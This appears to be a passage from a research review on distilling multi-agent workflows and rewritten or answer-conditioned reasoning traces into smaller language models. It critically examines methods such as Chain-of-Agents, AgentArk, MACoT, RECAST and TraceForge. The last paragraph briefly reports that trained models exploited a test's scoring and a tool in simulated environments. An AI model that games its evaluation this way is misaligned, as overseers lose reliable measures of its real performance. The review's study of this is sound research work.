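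*Overtaught, Underlearned* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran MAGDi on its original discussions between GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. A Mistral student with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.9% on four tasks before training, 68.7% after plain fine-tuning on every correct solution, and 69.8% with MAGDi. On three tasks that the training didn't cover, MAGDi did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning (63.5% against 64.0%). A smaller Qwen student showed the same pattern. The record of who had answered whom therefore added very little to the benefit of training on the solutions.

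Zhou and colleagues also sorted the correct solutions by whether the model had been right from the start, stayed right, corrected itself for the first time, or recovered after a lapse. A training text that contains only the solution loses this history. About 40% of the correct solutions repeated others with the same history, as measured in the student's own representation of the text, and dropping the repeats left accuracy within half a point of MAGDi's. The student then used the stored solutions as a reference to write new explanations for questions it still missed and for some it had solved. Training on these explanations gave the largest improvement, raising the Mistral average from 69.4% to 74.3%, while training again on the original solutions raised it only to 69.9%.

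### Chain-of-Agents: recording a run role by role

The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *Chain-of-Agents*, kept much more of the workflow. Their teacher is OAgents, an open-source system in which several agents search the web, read pages and check results. Software monitors each run and writes down which agent became active, the state of the reasoning just before it acted, and what it produced. The record is a sequence of such triples,

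$$\tau=\big((S_1,\phi_1,o_1),\,\dots,\,(S_T,\phi_T,o_T)\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the state, $\phi_t$ the active agent and $o_t$ the output. In the training text, tags mark each passage as thinking, a plan, a tool call, an observation, a reflection or the final answer. Fine-tuning masks the observations. At test time the student writes the tags itself, and real tools answer its calls. It isn't entirely alone, since a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters summarises the web pages it opens.

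The text preserves the order in which agents became active and what they wrote. It loses the boundaries between their contexts. A four-stage filter then decides which runs the student sees:

1. It removes runs with fewer than five interactions between agents and tools.
2. It removes runs with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or breaches of the instructions.
3. It makes runs without reflection rarer, and drops them altogether for mathematics and code.
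4. For search questions, it repeats runs in which a checking agent first gave the answer a low credibility score and the system then reached the right one.

The last two stages affect fidelity in a way that no single trace reveals. Every text may describe its run accurately, yet the collection as a whole makes the workflow look more self-critical than it was. The published description of the filter also doesn't quite fit the data. The 8,826 runs on factual questions average 4.35 interactions, which is impossible if each has at least five, unless the two counts use different definitions. And one figure caption calls the training texts "reformatted ReAct data". ReAct is the ordinary single-agent loop of thought, action and observation, so some of the texts may not have begun as multi-agent runs at all. (Other developers openly invent dialogues between agents from a single agent's run.)

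After fine-tuning, the OPPO team trained the students by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and, in code and mathematics, for correctly formatted tool calls. The table shows the students' scores before training, after fine-tuning and after both stages. The last column gives the fraction of the total gain achieved by fine-tuning alone.

| Test and student size | Before | Fine-tuned | With reinforcement learning | Share from fine-tuning |
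|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks), 32B | 6.8 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 90% |
| WebWalker (web navigation), 32B | 3.1 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 97% |
| Seven factual tests, 7B | 15.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming), 32B | 28.1 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 76% |
| Five mathematics tests, 32B | 36.6 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 57% |
| Five mathematics tests, 7B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 64.3 | 51% |

The untrained models had no tools, so the share of the gain attributed to fine-tuning includes whatever the tools contribute on their own. Reinforcement learning added little on web tasks but supplied nearly half of the gain in mathematics. Its share was even larger in the best-known result, where the 32-billion-parameter student scored 31.0% on the 2025 AIME after fine-tuning and 59.8% after both stages.

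On GAIA, the final student answered three fewer of the 103 questions correctly than OAgents, which scored 58.3% with GPT-4.1 as its model. On ten randomly chosen GAIA tasks, the student used about 24,000 tokens per successfully completed task, compared with 156,400 for OAgents, a reduction of 84.6%. WebThinker, another tool-using system, needed about 56,000 tokens, so some of the reduction relative to OAgents comes from using a single model, and the rest from shorter runs. The OPPO team credit their filter with removing redundant text.

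Students also differed in how well they used unfamiliar tools. The student trained only on code and mathematics correctly called a web search tool described only in the prompt. The student trained only on web search called the Python tool at the right moments, but usually got the format wrong, which made the call fail. So at least part of what the students learned about when to call a tool carried over to new tools, while getting the exact syntax right depended on practice.

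### AgentArk: three ways to learn from a debate

In *AgentArk*, by Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), five copies of one teacher model debate a question. Each answers the whole question separately, then reads the others' reasoning and revises its own, for at most three rounds. Another agent summarises the final answer. A separate model compares the agents' answers with the reference and discards those that are wrong. The researchers give priority to traces in which an agent corrected an earlier mistake after criticism, and they train student models on the debates in three ways.

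The simplest method is to fine-tune on a successful trace followed by the correct answer. The loss is the same as in chain-of-thought distillation and has no terms for agents or rounds, so the debate affects training only through the text it produced.

For the next method, another model reads the correct traces and picks out up to three that solve the problem in different ways. In simplified notation, the loss averages over these $k$ traces:

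$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(r_{i,t}\mid r_{i,<t},x).$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of trace $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the student. The student is thus trained on several lines of reasoning that reach the same answer, but not on the arguments that led an agent to switch from one to another.

The remaining method doesn't ask the student to copy the debate at all. It trains a process reward model, which gives each step of a trace a score $R_\phi$. At each point, training raises the score of a preferred step $r_t^+$ relative to a set $\mathcal{N}_t$ of steps from other agents' traces:

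$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}=-\sum_t\log\frac{e^{\sigma(R_\phi(r_t^+))/\kappa}}{e^{\sigma(R_\phi(r_t^+))/\kappa}+\sum_{r^-\in\mathcal{N}_t}e^{\sigma(R_\phi(r^-))/\kappa}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Luo and colleagues explain that this favours steps consistent with the debate's consensus. The student then writes several traces of its own for each question, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average:

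$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_\phi(o_i)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $o_i$ is one of the student's traces, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four traces score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their values of $\hat{A}$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from its starting point. Training an 8-billion-parameter student this way took about 20 hours on eight processors, while plain fine-tuning took six hours on one.

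The published training set sizes look like counts taken before filtering. The reported number of correct traces is exactly six times the number of questions for the two datasets with precise counts, and roughly six times for the other two, regardless of which teacher was used for the debate. That would require every agent to be right every time, which isn't credible on medical exam questions.

Across all their experiments, Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8% over the untrained student, with accuracy slightly below that of the debate itself. The detailed results show where the gain comes from. These are the percentages for students that trained and were tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen3-32B as the debating teacher:

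| Student | Untrained | Answers alone | Debate traces | Diverse traces | Step-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Step scoring was the only method that never lowered a score in this comparison, which supports the researchers' view that it is the most reliable. But diverse traces did better than step scoring for four of the five students. Gemma-7B also accounts for much of step scoring's mean gain, which falls from 3.3 points to 1.2 without it.

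Gains averaged 1 to 3% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 4 to 6% on tasks like those in training. Some of this transfer does not depend on debate. After step scoring on GSM8K, Llama3-8B's accuracy on MedMCQA's medical exam questions rose from 56.9% to 60.8%, but fine-tuning on GSM8K answers alone had the same effect.

Luo and colleagues also replaced debate with AgentVerse, another framework for agent cooperation. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen student's scores then changed by −0.05 to +0.36 points, which hardly supports their claim of consistent improvement across protocols. The student had little room to improve on GSM8K, where even debate had added only 0.9 points.

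Student size limits how much a larger debate can help. Going from five agents to ten or twenty brought modest gains for the 8-billion-parameter student but none for the 0.6-billion-parameter student, which sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that a very small model can't learn such varied reasoning. The smallest student averaged 42.63% on GSM8K whether the step-scoring model had 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters, which doesn't support their conclusion that the scoring model's size matters more than the student's.

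To assess the reasoning itself, they had another language model grade the students' traces on a few qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Debate traces | Diverse traces | Step-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checking intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Locating errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |

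Diverse traces got the highest marks on two of the four measures, although the accompanying text says step scoring led on all of them. More importantly, the grader saw only the text of the traces. A passage that describes a check can earn a high mark for checking even if the check had no effect on the answer, so these marks are evidence about style and readability, not faithfulness.

### MACoT: several agents write for a small student

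Tang and Zhao (2026), in *MACoT*, use several agents to write the training text itself. Their concern is that the long traces of models like DeepSeek-R1 overwhelm small students. The workflow starts from a mathematics problem and its official solution, and involves six kinds of agent:

- A decomposer rewrites the official solution in small steps.
- A verifier checks the steps, and the workflow drops the problem after three failed drafts.
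- Three analysts, only one of whom has the solution, list what is known, what is unknown and which techniques might help. They score one another's lists over two rounds, and the surviving items form a "problem passport" at the start of the trace.
- A coordinator assigns the remaining work to pairs of agents.
- In each pair, a student agent writes some steps without seeing the solution.
- A teacher agent, which does have the solution, then confirms those steps or adds a correction beneath them.

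The student agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the researchers later fine-tune, so the text should suit its vocabulary and style. DeepSeek-V3 plays the other roles. The finished trace keeps the student agent's real mistakes and their corrections, so it is more faithful than a polished solution would be. It leaves out the analysts' disagreements, the rejected drafts and the fact that the correcting agent knew the solution. The traces are answer-conditioned, like those STaR produced with hints. The user also sets the number of reflections before the agents begin, so it isn't spontaneous.

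After fine-tuning on 1,879 of these traces, the model averaged 50.0% on nine tests, up from 46.8%. The same model fine-tuned on R1's traces for the same problems fell to 42.2%, and its answers were more than six times as long. DeepSeek's own student models did very well on R1's traces, but DeepSeek trained them on far more traces, and Tang and Zhao adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Their result shows that a few long traces can harm a small model, but not that using a single teacher caused the drop, since the two sets of traces also differ in length, in which model wrote them and in whether it had access to the official solution.

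In an ablation, the teacher agent wrote all the steps after the passport, with no student agent and no reflections. The average over six tests was 56.6%, compared with 53.9% for the untrained model and 58.2% for the full method, so roughly 60% of the gain remained without the exchange between student and teacher agents. Removing the passport lowered the average more, to 55.1%.

Tang and Zhao also varied the number of reflections per trace. One worked slightly better than none, while two and four lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. They tested on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the best result on it, 16.7%, is five correct answers, so the advantage of one reflection over none is uncertain.

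### Generating conversations from a flowchart

Some workflows have no debate or open-ended search, only a fixed procedure. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, represent such a procedure as a graph

$$F=(N,\,E,\,n_0,\,T).$$

Each node in $N$ is one turn of a conversation, with a speaker and instructions for what to say. The edges in $E$ lead to possible next turns, and some can be followed only if a condition is met. The conversation begins at $n_0$ and ends at a node in $T$, such as a completed booking or a handover to a human. The researchers drew up procedures for booking travel, supporting Zoom users and handling insurance claims. The insurance procedure has 55 nodes and 2,381 possible paths, not counting loops.

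To produce a training text, software picks a path through the flowchart and details such as a destination and a budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes the conversation turn by turn, following the instructions at each node. The student trains on the dialogue without the instructions or node labels.

This removes all the reasoning from the training text. In the travel procedure, for example, an agent must judge whether it knows enough about the customer's wishes to suggest a trip. The path chosen for the training conversation already fixes the answer, and Claude writes dialogue to fit it. After training, the student has to make the judgement itself, but it doesn't write down the judgement or the reasons for it. An auditor can compare its behaviour with the flowchart but has no reasoning trace to read.

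The approach does transfer the procedure. On travel booking, a fine-tuned student with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.05 to 0.2 points higher on all five quality measures, each on a five-point scale, than the same model without fine-tuning. The second model got its instructions for each turn from an external program. Dennis and colleagues say this comparison isolates the effect of compilation, but only the student was trained on 1,912 conversations written by Claude, which could improve its manner as well as how well it follows the procedure. The student also failed slightly more often, in 11 of 200 conversations compared with 9 for the other model.

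The students failed less often than Claude controlled by such a program on travel (5.5% versus 24%) and insurance (9% versus 17%), and about equally often on Zoom support. Claude with the whole flowchart in its prompt did best. On insurance claims, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 92 to 98% of that quality at 1/462 of the cost. Claude wrote the training conversations, played the customers and graded the results, but GPT-4.1 gave similar grades.

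### Whether several teachers beat one

To show that cooperation between teachers improves a training text, a study has to compare that text with one teacher's text on the same questions, using the same model, tools and amount of data. AgentArk doesn't make this comparison. Its only baseline with teacher-free reasoning is self-distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Self-distillation added 0.99 points on GSM8K, and step scoring added 1.62. One Qwen3-32B trace per question would have been a simpler and more informative control.

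In the OPPO team's comparison, their 32-billion-parameter student scored 50.5% on GAIA after fine-tuning alone, while three others trained the same way from the same model scored 46.6%, 44.6% and 35.0%. These results are encouraging, but the students learned from different questions, and the lead over the closest one amounts to four answers. In mathematics, naive distillation is still hard to beat. With a code interpreter, the 32-billion-parameter Chain-of-Agents student solved 41.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after fine-tuning and 66.7% after reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's tool-free student of the same size. DeepSeek used over ten times as many samples, so the gap may be due more to the amount of data than to its kind.

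*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) has the most direct comparison between learning from one teacher and learning from a debate. Students that learned from one teacher averaged from 31.8 to 35.2 points, with Claude 3.5 as the best teacher. A student that learned from a debate among several teachers averaged 38.2. But the debate student also trained on preferences between correct and incorrect responses, so its three-point gain over the best single-teacher student combines the effects of more teachers, their discussion and a different objective. *MAD-OPD* (2026) has controls that could separate the effect of more teachers from that of discussion. In one, the stronger teacher guides the student alone, and in another, two teachers guide it without seeing each other's responses.

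These studies give good evidence that correct reasoning from several sources is useful training data, but much weaker evidence that the discussion itself adds something. MAGDi's graph improved only slightly on plain fine-tuning, which is evidence against a large effect from discussion.

### What a role means when no other agent is present

In a workflow, a second agent is useful because it may have information that the first agent lacks, or may not have made the same mistake. When the student writes a passage labeled as verification, the same parameters that produced the draft produce the passage, with the draft already in view. The difference is greater in MACoT, because the teacher agent could spot errors by looking at the official solution, while the student learns to write the correction but will never have that solution.

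Fine-tuning only weakly rewards the student for turning such a passage into a real check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the checks in the training texts approve the draft. A student that ignores the draft and always gives approval a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 on the verdict, while a student that checks perfectly has a loss of 0. Real checking can therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.33, on one word of a long trace. Repeating the runs in which a check failed, as the OPPO team does, makes the verdict harder to guess and the incentive somewhat stronger.

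Published examples show that a check can contain little. To illustrate debate, Luo and colleagues use a problem about coloured eggs in which all five agents immediately get 27, then confirm one another's arithmetic without correcting anything. Their distilled student also gets 27, repeats its whole solution, and adds that "the reasoning provided in the final answer is correct". In one run, a Chain-of-Agents student reflects on its own work in the third person ("The model correctly identifies the city") and rates it "Good" under three headings. It raises one sensible doubt, about whether Chicago has a landmark named after the city's namesake, but the ratings read like a form that an evaluator in the original system had to fill in.

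Imitated self-corrections can also do harm. Tang and Zhao give an example of a small model trained on long traces that reasons correctly until it writes a sentence of self-doubt, then makes an error. If that sentence caused the error, it did influence the answer, so a self-correction can be faithful and still make the answer worse.

A student model can still check itself if it repeats the work instead of restating the result, just as people find mistakes in their sums by doing them again. The check is stronger when the student runs code, because the interpreter's output doesn't depend on what the student expects. How a passage is labelled matters less than whether it would have come out differently if the draft had been wrong. Researchers can test this by planting an error in the draft and seeing whether the student catches it, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Tang and Zhao report such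 a test.

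## When the training trace is rewritten or reconstructed after the run

The OPPO team's training texts tag the roles in recorded runs, and MACoT's training texts keep a student agent's real mistakes. Other developers change the record much more before training a student on it. Some describe a program's calculation as if a model had worked it out, some write a discussion for an agent that worked alone, and some give a model the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

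People who rewrite traces usually have a practical reason. A student model that won't have tools can't learn much from tool calls, and many providers no longer show their models' reasoning. The rewritten steps may well be true and easier to learn from. But a correct derivation of 700 dollars is not evidence that the teacher reached that figure the same way, and it can mislead anyone who later uses the dataset to study the teacher.

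### Tool calls turned into prose

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, wanted a student without tools to learn mathematics from an agent that has them. Their solver agent, GPT-4.1-mini, plans a solution and then calls functions from SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra and calculus. It solved about 11,600 of 25,000 problems, and only those runs became training text. Three more agents, all based on the same model, then rewrite each run:

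- A translator receives a function's name, description and inputs, but not its output, and solves that small problem in words.
- A judge compares the translator's result with the function's output. If they differ, the translator tries again, up to three times.
- A rephraser merges the plan, the calls and the translations into one flowing solution. Its prompt forbids any mention of SymPy or code.

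In a problem about tangent circles, for example, one call solved two equations and returned the points (1, √15) and (1, −√15). The translator's version subtracts one equation from the other to get x = 1, then substitutes that value to find y. In the stock example, the run contains the code 100 / 10 * 70 and the output 700. The rewritten text might be "At 10 dollars a share, 100 dollars bought 10 shares. At 70 dollars each, they are worth 700 dollars." Both sentences are true, but an interpreter did the arithmetic, and the student learns to write as if it had done the arithmetic itself.

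The translation is still a real derivation, because the translator has to reach the result without seeing it. But when all the translator's attempts fail, the pipeline keeps the original call, so the rephraser has a result with no derivation and may not mention where it came from. These failures were most common with inequalities and systems of linear equations. The judge checks only the individual translations, not the merged text.

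Searches would be harder to translate into prose than calculations. Apple's share price in 2010 can't be derived, so the translation could only state it, and the student would learn to state such facts from memory. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because all their tools are mathematical.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the rewritten solutions. These are its scores, in percent:

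| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8 | 10.0 | +2.2 |
| Olympiad Bench | 41.2 | 43.1 | +1.9 |
| AMC | 51.2 | 52.4 | +1.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 78.2 | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.1 | −4.4 |

The gains on the harder tests are smaller than the losses on the easier ones. On a set of 90 AIME problems, like the one Kang and colleagues used, the first row would mean nine correct answers instead of seven. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to a tendency to overcomplicate simple problems, but their example only partly supports this, because the error in it is a misreading of the question. In a word problem about animals' weights, a frog weighs 20 pounds more than a bird, but the student model writes that a snake does and gets a total of 270 pounds instead of 260.

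The only baseline is the untrained student, so it is unclear whether the tool runs made better training text than GPT-4.1-mini's plain chains of thought would have. Tools do increase the number of hard problems with a correct trace. In a separate test on 50 difficult intermediate algebra problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 36% with the toolkit and 20% without it.

### Collaboration written afterwards

In *ProST* (2025), researchers from Stony Brook University and Oracle wanted to train three small models to work as a team. An orchestrator sets subtasks, an executor writes code to complete them, and a critic comments when the executor can't fix an error. To get training runs, they first had Llama-3.3-70B work alone in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo. It produced 2,844 successful runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrote each one as the work of three agents, and 2,708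 of the rewritten runs (95%) passed validation in AppWorld.

AppWorld judges a run by checking the final state of its databases against human-written conditions, so rerunning the actions is good evidence that the code does the job. Rerunning them can't test the conversation around the code, because no critic existed when Llama chose its actions. Suppose the agent in the stock example looks up the wrong company, notices the mistake and searches again. Even if a rewritten version had a critic point out the mistake, the two searches would return the same results.

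The invented division of labour helped only slightly. Teams of fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models completed 25.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.4% for a single fine-tuned model of that size. With 14-billion-parameter models, teams completed 35.7% and a single model 34.5%. Introducing the subtasks gradually during training raised the teams' results to 30.4% and 42.3%, but that gain came from the training schedule, since the rewritten runs were the same.

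### Traces written with the answer in view

Answer-conditioned traces helped STaR, and many later pipelines adopted the idea. More recent experiments suggest that it can be costly.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces that ended correctly, and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

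| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The original model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on answer-conditioned traces clearly hurt its performance there. Traces from two other teacher models had a similar effect, lowering a Qwen3-8B student's score by 10 and 15 points. Filtering for correct answers can't catch the problem, since every trace in both sets passes the filter. These tests score only final answers, but researchers have used medical problems to examine whether such traces also affect errors in individual steps.

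About 47% of the answer-conditioned traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% of the others. In the stock example, such a trace might open with "The investment is now worth 700 dollars" and then fit the share prices to that figure. When Lee and colleagues trained a student on those early-answer traces alone, it scored 64.2% on MATH-500. After they deleted the line in each trace that first gave the answer, about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%.

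The drop in the student's score came mainly from asking the model to argue towards a conclusion, more than from showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%, and with the most neutral instruction it scored 94.3%.

Lee and colleagues also replicated STaR's approach by adding answer-conditioned traces only for problems the model had failed. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%. The same step could have helped STaR because its test, CommonsenseQA, is multiple-choice, and Lee and colleagues found no loss on such tests. STaR's model, GPT-J, was also much weaker than Qwen3-8B, so it could have had more to gain from questions it couldn't yet answer.

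Telling the model to keep the answer to itself seems an obvious remedy. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested it with several measures of how much a trace depends on the answer. One of them compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

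Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer and $R$ is a trace of $|R|$ tokens, with $R_{<t}$ the part before token $t$. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If adding "700 dollars" to the context raises one of them to 0.95, the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits, and that position in the trace adds about 0.71 to the sum.

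When the model was told not to reveal the answer until the end, its traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer (a scaled score of 40.2, down from 41.9), but their dependence on it, by the measure above, rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep it in mind. The comparison is suggestive, but these measurements don't establish that the model works the same way.

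They had more success when the model first turned the answer into an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan" or "infer", without specific values, and then wrote the trace from that outline. This lowered the score to 33.3. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, a student trained on these traces scored 48.2, compared with 44.0 for one trained on ordinary answer-conditioned traces and 45.2 for one trained on the teacher's normal reasoning. A trace written by a model that has seen the answer can therefore be better training text than one written without it, at least for this kind of task.

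Results were worse on competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems before training, but only 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces and 44.2% with the best version of the outline method. Peng and colleagues note that their training questions included little mathematics of this level, so the visible answers may not explain the whole drop.

### Using the answer only for repairs

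A developer can also reserve the answer for cases where the teacher goes wrong. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared five ways to generate traces for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question:

1. Use the teacher's ordinary traces.
2. Use only those that end in the correct answer.
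3. Always give the teacher the answer and ask for an explanation.
4. Use ordinary traces, but replace the wrong ones with such explanations.
5. Use ordinary traces, but give the teacher the answer when it is wrong and ask it to correct its reasoning.

Always supplying the answer made the students worse, while using it selectively seemed to help. In the longer comparison that followed, with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, students trained on corrected traces averaged 52.5% and those trained on ordinary traces 51.6%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the averages were 52.7% and 52.8%, so the benefit of correction is doubtful. The harm from method 3 seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiment, which found no loss on multiple-choice tests. However, their students trained on mathematics, whereas Goncharov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for both training and testing.

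Repair produced a stronger result in REDIST, a method from *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Each question comes with documents that contain the evidence, and the student first drafts four solutions. The method picks one draft, preferring those with correct answers, and a teacher revises it against the documents. If the draft is wrong, the teacher also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning. A frozen copy of the student is then given each version, and the method keeps the one that makes this copy most confident in the correct answer.

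The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen3-8B after training on MuSiQue:

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers alone | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| REDIST without repairs | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Repairing drafts hardly changed scores on questions like those in training but added six points on the unfamiliar test. Starting from the student's draft mattered even more, since the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 48.3% when the teacher wrote new traces without seeing the drafts. These results make a good case for fitting the traces to the student, but they don't show that the teacher needed the answer, because no variant had the teacher repair wrong drafts without it.

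The repaired text does not show the student's mistake or that the teacher had access to the answer. The selection step could also favour a trace that simply reveals the answer, since that would make the frozen copy confident. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the answer does not prove that each step is correct.

### Reasoning written for another model's answer

When a provider shows only a short solution, developers can ask the same teacher to expand it. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) send a separate query for each step. They tell the teacher that its earlier answer may be wrong and ask it to derive the step from the problem before comparing the result with the draft. If asked to explain why x = 3 solves √((x − 1)²) = 2, the teacher could check that answer correctly but miss x = −1, whereas a fresh derivation should find both. Students trained on the assembled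 solutions did best in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published methods. Each solution reads as one derivation, but the teacher expanded each step without access to its expansions of the others.

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a different model, the decoder, reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the complete answer. The decoder writes a first-person account that identifies the task, picks a strategy, derives the result and checks it. A cleaner then removes any sign that the text is a reconstruction.

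The decoder is also prompted to explain which approaches "I" considered and why "I" abandoned them. In the stock example, it might write that it first thought of adjusting the price for a share split and then decided against it. We can't tell from the answer whether the original model ever considered a split. Training on such a passage may teach a useful habit, but the passage is an invented account of the original model's reasoning.

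Wang and colleagues describe their traces as "auditable", meaning well organised, self-contained and free of early answers. They acknowledge that a trace can have all these qualities and still be a rationalisation, and they call the trace a proxy for the hidden reasoning. Their controlled test put one MATH-500 problem through the whole pipeline, which confirms that the software runs. They report no student accuracy, so the value of the traces as training data is unknown.

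*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) provides such a test. It trains a generator from the Qwen family on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to reconstruct a missing trace from the question and answer. A critic learns to distinguish real traces from generated ones, and the two then train against each other. After this training, the generator can write Qwen-style reasoning for any model's answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66 and generated ones 0.68. When the critic picked the best of four generated traces, the average rose to 0.82. Since generated traces scored higher than real ones, the score measures how typical a trace looks. It doesn't measure whether the steps are correct or describe what a model did.

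Wang then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples of coding work, varying who wrote the traces and the answers. The last two columns give the percentage of programming problems solved:

| Source of the trace | Source of the answer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| TraceForge | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
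| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.1 | 60.1 |

With the same questions and answers, the student trained on invented traces scored higher than the one trained on Claude's own. Its lead on MBPP+ held at every checkpoint, but its lead on HumanEval+ is less certain, because the score of the student trained on Claude's traces swung from 66.5% to 33.5% and back to 64.6% during training. Each result also comes from a single training run. Reconstruction can also go badly wrong, as Trace Inversion, an earlier method of synthesising reasoning, had very low scores.

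Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from its own family's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are in that style too and gave much worse results. But those traces came with different answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the traces and how much to the answers.

### Repeating the run with a hint

A provider may show an agent's actions but not its thoughts. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses the actions as a hint for a new run instead of inventing the missing thoughts. The hint can be the full list of tool calls, only the tool names, or a summary that the model being trained writes itself. In the stock example, the hint might be "search for two share prices, then run a calculation". The model must write its own thoughts and act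 in the real environment.

Their main method, π-Distill, trains one model in two roles. As the teacher it sees the hint, and as the student it doesn't. The teacher's objective is

$$J_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,I)}\big[R(o,s)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ writes thoughts and actions $o$ in a context $s$ with the hint $I$, and earns a reward $R$ for succeeding. The last term measures how much the hint changes the model's behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Training therefore favours successful runs that a model without the hint could plausibly produce. A second objective trains the student to reproduce the teacher's successful runs. This addresses the weakness Lee and colleagues found, where traces relied on an answer the student would never have.

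A related method, on-policy self-distillation, lets the student act without the hint and penalises it for departing from what the teacher would do. Penaloza and colleagues tested both methods on simulated customer service and travel planning, with hints from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. Because that model's reasoning is open, they could also train a baseline on the full traces, followed by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, both methods outperformed that baseline, so access to the original reasoning was not essential. Models exploited the travel test's scoring and a tool in the customer-service test, so the researchers changed the scoring and removed the tool. The resulting scores aren't comparable with those from the standard versions.

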